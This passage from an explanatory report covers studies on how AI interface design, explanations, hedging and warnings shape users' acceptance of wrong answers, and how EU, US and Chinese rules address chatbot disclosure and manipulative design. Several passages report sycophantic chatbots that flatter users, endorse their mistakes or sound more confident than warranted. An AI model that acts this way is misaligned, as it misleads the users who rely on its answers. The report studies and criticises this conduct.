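Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that splits an AI's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, links each claim to its evidence, and shows which claims have no support and what the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it to revise an AI-drafted text, and revised another text with ordinary citations.

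The researchers trusted the language model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations (3.68 compared with 4.22 out of 7), but they did not edit the text more. On a scale where 1 means no edits, reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations. They also found PaperTrail less usable (4.48 compared with 5.05). Over half mentioned time pressure, since they had about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. One said they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

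The measure of reliance counts changed words, whether or not the original words were wrong. It therefore can't show whether participants caught more errors, and someone who checked a sound paragraph and left it alone would look as reliant as someone who never read it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, partly because slow responses had kept some of them from using the features. The study does show that lower trust need not lead to more editing when people are short of time.

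A simpler design shows only the relevant passages. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the extracted answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

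The paper gives overall acceptance and accuracy. Because the share of wrong answers is known, these two figures are enough to estimate how many right and wrong answers people accepted.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (estimated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
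| Wrong answers accepted (estimated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Discriminability, d′ (estimated) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Response bias, c (estimated) | −0.3 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

People who read explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people who read passages. But d′, which measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, was nearly the same in all three groups. The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, and the passages made them a little too willing to reject them. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it.

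Which of these is better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm an error does. Suppose it gets 5 answers in 100 wrong. At these rates, people shown explanations would accept 3 wrong answers and reject about 2 right ones, while people shown passages would accept 1 wrong answer and reject about 15 right ones. Rechecking 15 good entries to catch two more errors may be worthwhile for a medical database, but it probably isn't for a casual question.

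The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but they had asked that model to justify the answer it was given, though its explanations sometimes contradicted the answer anyway. A model asked to check the answers would presumably have exposed more errors.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

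Another approach is to have users commit to their own answer before they see the assistant's. Any disagreement then gives them a reason to think again. Bo and colleagues had all their participants do this, and they point out that it forces people to think even without any other intervention.

Answering a question before seeing the assistant's advice is far from complete protection against wrong advice. In one study, participants who answered first and then saw plain advice still accepted 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people also answered first and often gave up correct answers after talking to the assistant. Because everyone in these experiments answered first, the results don't measure how much doing so helped.

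The value of answering first also depends on what people know. Participants got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the correct answer when either their own or the advice was right. Answering first preserves what users know so they can compare it with the advice, but someone with no idea how often adults need a vaccine has only a guess to compare. Kim and colleagues left this step out of their medical experiment because they did not expect people to be able to answer alone.

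Withholding the assistant's final answer goes further, since users have to work it out from the argument or the calculation. On the logic questions, this lowered acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 37% and of right advice from 66% to 58%. In the jar task, people had to do the last step of arithmetic themselves, and many ignored the advice. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, so people were about equally able to tell good advice from bad with or without the final answer (d′ was about 0.3 in both cases). They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first attempt. Students may benefit from that effort, but most people use an assistant to avoid it.

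### Why warnings wear out

People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and doubt that their reminder would keep working over months of use. Their participants saw it four times in an experiment that took about ten minutes. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI systems often attach the same disclaimer to many kinds of response, so a recipe may carry the same one as a drug dose.

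A selective warning should stay effective for longer, but keeping it effective becomes harder as assistants improve. Such a warning might, for example, appear on 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Warnings per 100 answers | Share of warnings that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 67% |
| 5% | 13.5 | 30% |
| 1% | 10.7 | 7% |

The warning detects errors equally well in all three rows. But with the best assistant, a user who checks every warning will find nothing wrong 13 times out of 14, and may reasonably stop checking. To keep 30% of its warnings justified at an error rate of 1%, the assistant would have to warn on fewer than 2% of correct answers. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only where errors are particularly likely, which also increases the share that are justified.

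### The cost of seeming unsure

Remedies that express doubt tend to make a product less appealing. In the study by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges lowered people's wish to use the AI search engine from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but did not change how trustworthy people thought it was. Impersonal hedges did not lower people's wish to use it, but they also did less to improve accuracy. All three remedies that Bo and colleagues tested made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. Average satisfaction with the car search was lower with coloured measurements (3.7 and 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2 without colour), but the differences were not significant.

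In the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, people rated advice as more useful on a four-point scale when the AI expressed high rather than low confidence (2.48 compared with 1.87). The difference between deserved and undeserved confidence was much smaller (2.21 compared with 2.09). A company that went by such ratings would raise them about five times as much by making its AI sound confident as by making it confident only when it should be. Caoui similarly found that arena voters mark down tentative answers.

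Users also can't reward a company for preventing errors they never notice. In an earlier experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, 90 people compared cars using either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. On a question that the AI tended to get wrong, 93% of people using the search engine chose correctly, but only 47% of those using the AI did. Yet people rated the two tools as equally reliable, and they enjoyed the AI tool far more (4.41 versus 3.10 out of 5), partly because it was about twice as fast.

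Users and companies may accept evidence more readily than expressions of doubt. In the fact-checking study by Irons and colleagues, people missed far fewer errors with passages than with AI explanations, and they found the passages as easy to use and not significantly less useful. A company could add passages without making its assistant sound less sure, though the passages would need to be relevant to the answer.

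## Disclosure duties and design rules

Honest signs of doubt tend to make an assistant less appealing, so a company that adds them may lose users to rivals that don't. A law that applied to every company would reduce that risk. It could require companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, require them to disclose how often the assistant is wrong, or limit how they design it.

Most of the new rules for chatbots concern telling users that they are talking to an AI. This kind of disclosure probably does the least to correct trust, because people who open ChatGPT or Claude already know that they are using an AI. Bans on manipulation and deception cover more of the design, but they mostly protect people against serious harm or unfair sales practices. Probably none of them covers a friendly, polished assistant that is simply wrong too often.

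### Telling users that they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems such as chatbots to design them so that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this is meant to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. However, the required notice carries no information about the system's accuracy.

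The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but left formal adoption until translations were ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June that members had approved measures to simplify compliance. The duty to identify chatbots went ahead on schedule, but Munteanu (2026), in *AI Act impune deja transparență firmelor*, reports that some other requirements have been postponed until 2027 and 2028.

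According to the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the product an "assistant" or stating that it "uses LLMs". Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people are vulnerable, may become attached to the system, or face a higher risk of being misled, as with health, legal or financial advice. The system must also disclose what it is when asked.

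Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with an AI, but the Commission wants this exception limited to cases with "almost no doubt left". A human profile picture or a human-sounding voice makes the exception harder to justify. So does an audience that includes children or people who know little about AI, which means that providers can hardly use the exception for an assistant open to the public.

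A warm, well-designed assistant that is often wrong could comply by displaying "You are interacting with an AI system" at the start and repeating it during medical conversations, without correcting its errors or changing its name, emojis or confident tone.

Laws elsewhere impose similar duties, mainly on companion chatbots. The table covers two American state laws and the draft rules on human-like AI that China's internet regulator published in December 2025.

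| Rule | What it covers | When users must get a notice or reminder |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI systems that interact directly with people | By the first interaction, with reminders in riskier settings |
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, but not, for example, those used only for customer service | If a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human; for known minors in any case, with reminders at least every three hours |
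| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | AI companions that remember earlier conversations and keep up a personal dialogue | At the start, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours in long conversations |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally | On first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence, plus a prompt to pause after two hours |

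California requires a "clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is artificial, and New York requires a notification that the user is "not communicating with a human". Both states also require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. These laws address attachment and self-harm more than wrong answers. A general assistant that builds a relationship with its users could also fall under them, and would then have to give the same kind of notice.

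### What a notice changes

There is little reason to expect such notices to reduce overreliance on a general assistant. In most of the experiments on AI advice, participants knew the advice came from an AI and still accepted wrong answers. A banner stating only that a sycophantic chatbot was an AI also made no detectable difference.

A notice could matter more where people might think they are dealing with a person, such as on the phone, on social media or in an email from an AI agent. Even there, it may change how much people trust a message more than how much the message influences them, as in the experiment where Cheng and colleagues told people that a reply came from a human or an AI.

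Research on human advisers shows that disclosure can backfire. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) ran six experiments on advisers who stood to gain if people took their advice. When advisers disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, and could comply more as a result. Refusing had become awkward because it would deny the adviser a benefit that both of them now knew about.

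The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, when the adviser did not know that the person had learned of it, when people could change their minds later, or when they decided in private, all of which make refusal less insulting to the adviser.

The effect may not carry over to AI assistants, because an assistant has no income to lose and people usually decide alone what to do with its answer. Heyselaar's participants no longer seemed to worry about offending a desktop computer. Someone attached to an AI companion that recommends a paid upgrade might still feel the pressure, but that is a guess. More generally, a disclosure can lower trust and leave behaviour unchanged or worse.

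Disclosure can also lower readers' trust in a publisher without helping them judge the text. In an experiment first published in 2023, Toff and Simon found that Americans trusted news less when it was labeled as produced by AI, although they did not rate the articles as less accurate. Listing an article's sources largely removed the loss of trust. If publishers lose trust by disclosing their use of AI, they have a reason to disclose as little as the law allows.

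Frequent reminders, such as those New York requires every three hours, may also lose their effect with repetition, as other warnings do. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges the risk of "banner blindness" and asks for notices that suit the context.

### Telling users how often it is wrong

A notice about errors would be closer to what users need. Article 15 of the AI Act imposes such a duty, but not for ordinary chatbots. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to declare each system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Those instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, not to the applicant. The high-risk rules have also been delayed, and Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that penalties under them are on hold.

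Consumer law could fill part of the gap. In its guidelines, the European Commission points out that existing EU directives prohibit misleading actions or omissions about a product's main characteristics and require traders to describe those characteristics before a sale. The Commission says only that the use of AI may itself be a main characteristic, but one could argue that the error rate of a paid medical chatbot is one too.

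American law works in a similar way. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2025, it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found the detector only 53% accurate on general text. Companies must therefore be able to support the accuracy claims they make, but it is much harder to act against a company that makes no claim and only implies accuracy through a confident tone.

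A single published error rate would also have limited use. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of everyday questions right but only 70% of medical ones, and one question in five is medical. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A user who relied on that figure would trust its medical answers far too much and its other answers slightly too little. Separate figures for each subject would be better, because users could see which subjects need more checking, though not which answers are wrong.

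Someone would also have to choose the test questions. Companies that pick the best of many private versions of a model for a leaderboard would probably pick a flattering test too, unless a regulator or an independent body set it.

Even an accurate error rate might only make people warier of every answer, as happened when Li, Yang and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident.

### Bans on manipulation and deception

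Design rules could restrict the cues themselves. The strictest in force in the EU is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if these materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if the distortion also leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

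An assistant that is warm and often wrong would probably escape this ban. Its developer may have trained it on user ratings without intending to manipulate anyone, and it is at least open to dispute whether flattery learned this way counts as "purposefully" manipulative. A regulator would also have to show that the manner of the answer, not just its content, changed the decision. The Florida lawsuit over ChatGPT's medical advice illustrates how hard that would be. Most wrong answers also do no significant harm individually, even if millions of them together do.

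Still, the Commission's guidelines state that complying with Article 50's notice requirement does not make a system lawful under Article 5.

China's draft goes further than either. It bars providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also bars them from using misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. As worded, the second rule could cover an assistant whose flattery leads people to accept bad advice, though it leaves open what counts as unreasonable. A company could easily evade the ban on certain goals by recording only "user satisfaction" as its goal.

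Australia's government has proposed banning AI chatbots that create "emotional intimacy". Critics have called the plan "Orwellian" censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create 'emotional intimacy'*. Such a ban would affect persona more than any disclosure duty does, but it targets attachment, so it would still allow a brisk, impersonal assistant that stated falsehoods with total confidence.

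### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that neither the Parliament nor the member states have yet taken a position on the proposal, and that the act would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

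Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit traders from designing online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU already has a rule in nearly the same words, but it covers only online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface, including chatbot makers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

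Article 10's protection against wrong answers would depend largely on the meaning of "economic behaviour". EU consumer law deals with transactional decisions, such as whether to buy something. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal would explicitly count continuing to use a service as one. The rule could then cover a persona that keeps people chatting, but it might not cover one that makes them believe the wrong vaccine schedule, unless a court found that they kept using the assistant because they overestimated its accuracy.

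The proposal may therefore be better suited to human-like design than to the problem of wrong answers. Human-like design seems to prolong conversations more than it raises trust.

An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports on a leaked draft, gives the ten original entries, which include making it harder to cancel than to sign up, pre-ticking boxes for extra purchases, nagging people to reverse a decision, using confusing double negatives, and sending fake notifications that someone has been in touch.

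None of the ten entries concerns tone, length, formatting, citations or displayed reasoning. The closest bans false claims about how popular a product is. It might not cover the made-up helpfulness figures that affected trust in Li and Aral's experiment, because those described information and not a product for sale, but it would be easy to extend.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the proposal would also require services to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be foreseen to do so. According to the reports on the leaked draft, these include AI features that simulate a human relationship to prolong use. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that this proposal and another on children's safety online are the first EU legislative texts to include "addictive design" in their operative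 provisions.

Suppose, generously, that a warm manner counted as such a feature, and that it raised acceptance of wrong answers from 35% to 53%, as Yazan and colleagues estimated for the chatbot they tested. If warmth were the default and one user in ten switched it off, average acceptance would fall only to about 51%. If the assistant were neutral by default and one user in ten switched warmth on, average acceptance would be about 37%. Users have the same choice in both cases, so nearly all of the benefit depends on the default.

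Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes a related complaint in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written on behalf of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. She welcomes the new prohibitions but thinks the proposal still leaves too much work to users.

### What the companies have promised

Leading developers' published rules deal more directly than most laws with the cues that affect users' trust. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says the assistant should not be sycophantic, because it exists to help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out sycophancy and flattery, and says Claude "should not actively optimize for engagement or reliance". It also says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

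A warm but often wrong assistant that followed these rules would stop agreeing with users' mistakes and admit when it was unsure. This would be an improvement, because agreement and confident wording are among the cues with the best evidence of an effect on trust. The rules have less to do with layout, typeface or a synthetic voice, which product designers choose rather than the model.

But companies can rewrite these instructions, and their models may not follow them. A written rule does little if nobody measures whether the product follows it. OpenAI's document warned against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

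### Testing users before release

Before releasing a product, a company could also test whether people can judge its answers. As in the experiments with fixed answers, it could show the same answers to two groups, one using the old interface or persona and the other using the new one, and count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.

A new design would fail if people accepted more wrong answers without also accepting enough additional right ones to justify it. This rule would reject a cue that merely makes people more accepting, but allow one that helps them tell good answers from bad, such as a link to a relevant passage. No one would have to decide in advance whether emojis or bold text are misleading.

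A company with millions of users could collect enough data to test whether a design leads people to accept more wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 35% to 53%, it would need about 115 independent judgements of wrong answers for each design. Detecting a rise from 35% to 40% would take nearly 1,500 per design. Real tests would need somewhat more, because several judgements by the same person are not independent.

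The harder problems are practical. If a new persona changes the answers as well as their tone, the company also has to measure the model's error rate, since a test with fixed answers would capture only the effect of tone. A short test full of errors also has the same limits as the experiments in predicting everyday use.

Companies also have a legal reason not to run such tests voluntarily. If a company found that its new design made people accept more errors and released it anyway, the test results would be evidence of intent, which is missing from the public record. A duty to test would remove the legal advantage of not knowing, but none of the laws and proposals described here clearly imposes one on an ordinary assistant.

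### Objections to limits on design

Many people like warm assistants, and a rule that made every product sound neutral would override that preference to prevent errors that some users never encounter. Caoui's estimates show how much tastes in style differ. This objection is strong against a ban on warmth but weaker against a neutral default, which users can change. It is also weaker against a limit on sycophancy, because people who choose a friendly assistant have not necessarily chosen one that endorses their mistakes. They often mistake sycophantic answers for objective ones, so they can hardly have chosen sycophancy knowingly.

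Accessibility is a more concrete worry, because several of the features that can raise trust also make an assistant usable. Blind people may depend on speech, simple layouts help people who read with difficulty, and headings and emphasis help people learn. The European Commission recommends plain wording and a mix of text, sound and images for the notices under Article 50. Rules that treated fluent speech or clear layout as suspect, or that made every answer harder to read to slow readers down, would do most harm to the people who most need these features. This is a good reason to regulate a feature's effect on people's judgement rather than the feature itself.

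The most serious difficulty is defining misleading design. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, raises a similar objection to the new EU category of addictive design, arguing that if features are addictive because they lead to "excessive" use, then books and television may be addictive too (ITIF, 2026). The same problem arises with designs that affect trust, since a tidy layout makes no false statement and a long explanation may be long because the subject is complicated. The technology workers interviewed by Díaz and colleagues had similar trouble with the term "human-like".

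General wording such as "likely to deceive or manipulate" avoids the need for a list of banned designs, but then someone has to prove manipulation case by case. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues that existing rules have failed because enforcement is too slow and complicated. A blacklist is easier to enforce, but it can name only designs that are nearly always unfair, such as a fake notification. Most cues that raise trust in AI answers don't belong on a blacklist, because whether they do harm depends on the assistant's accuracy.
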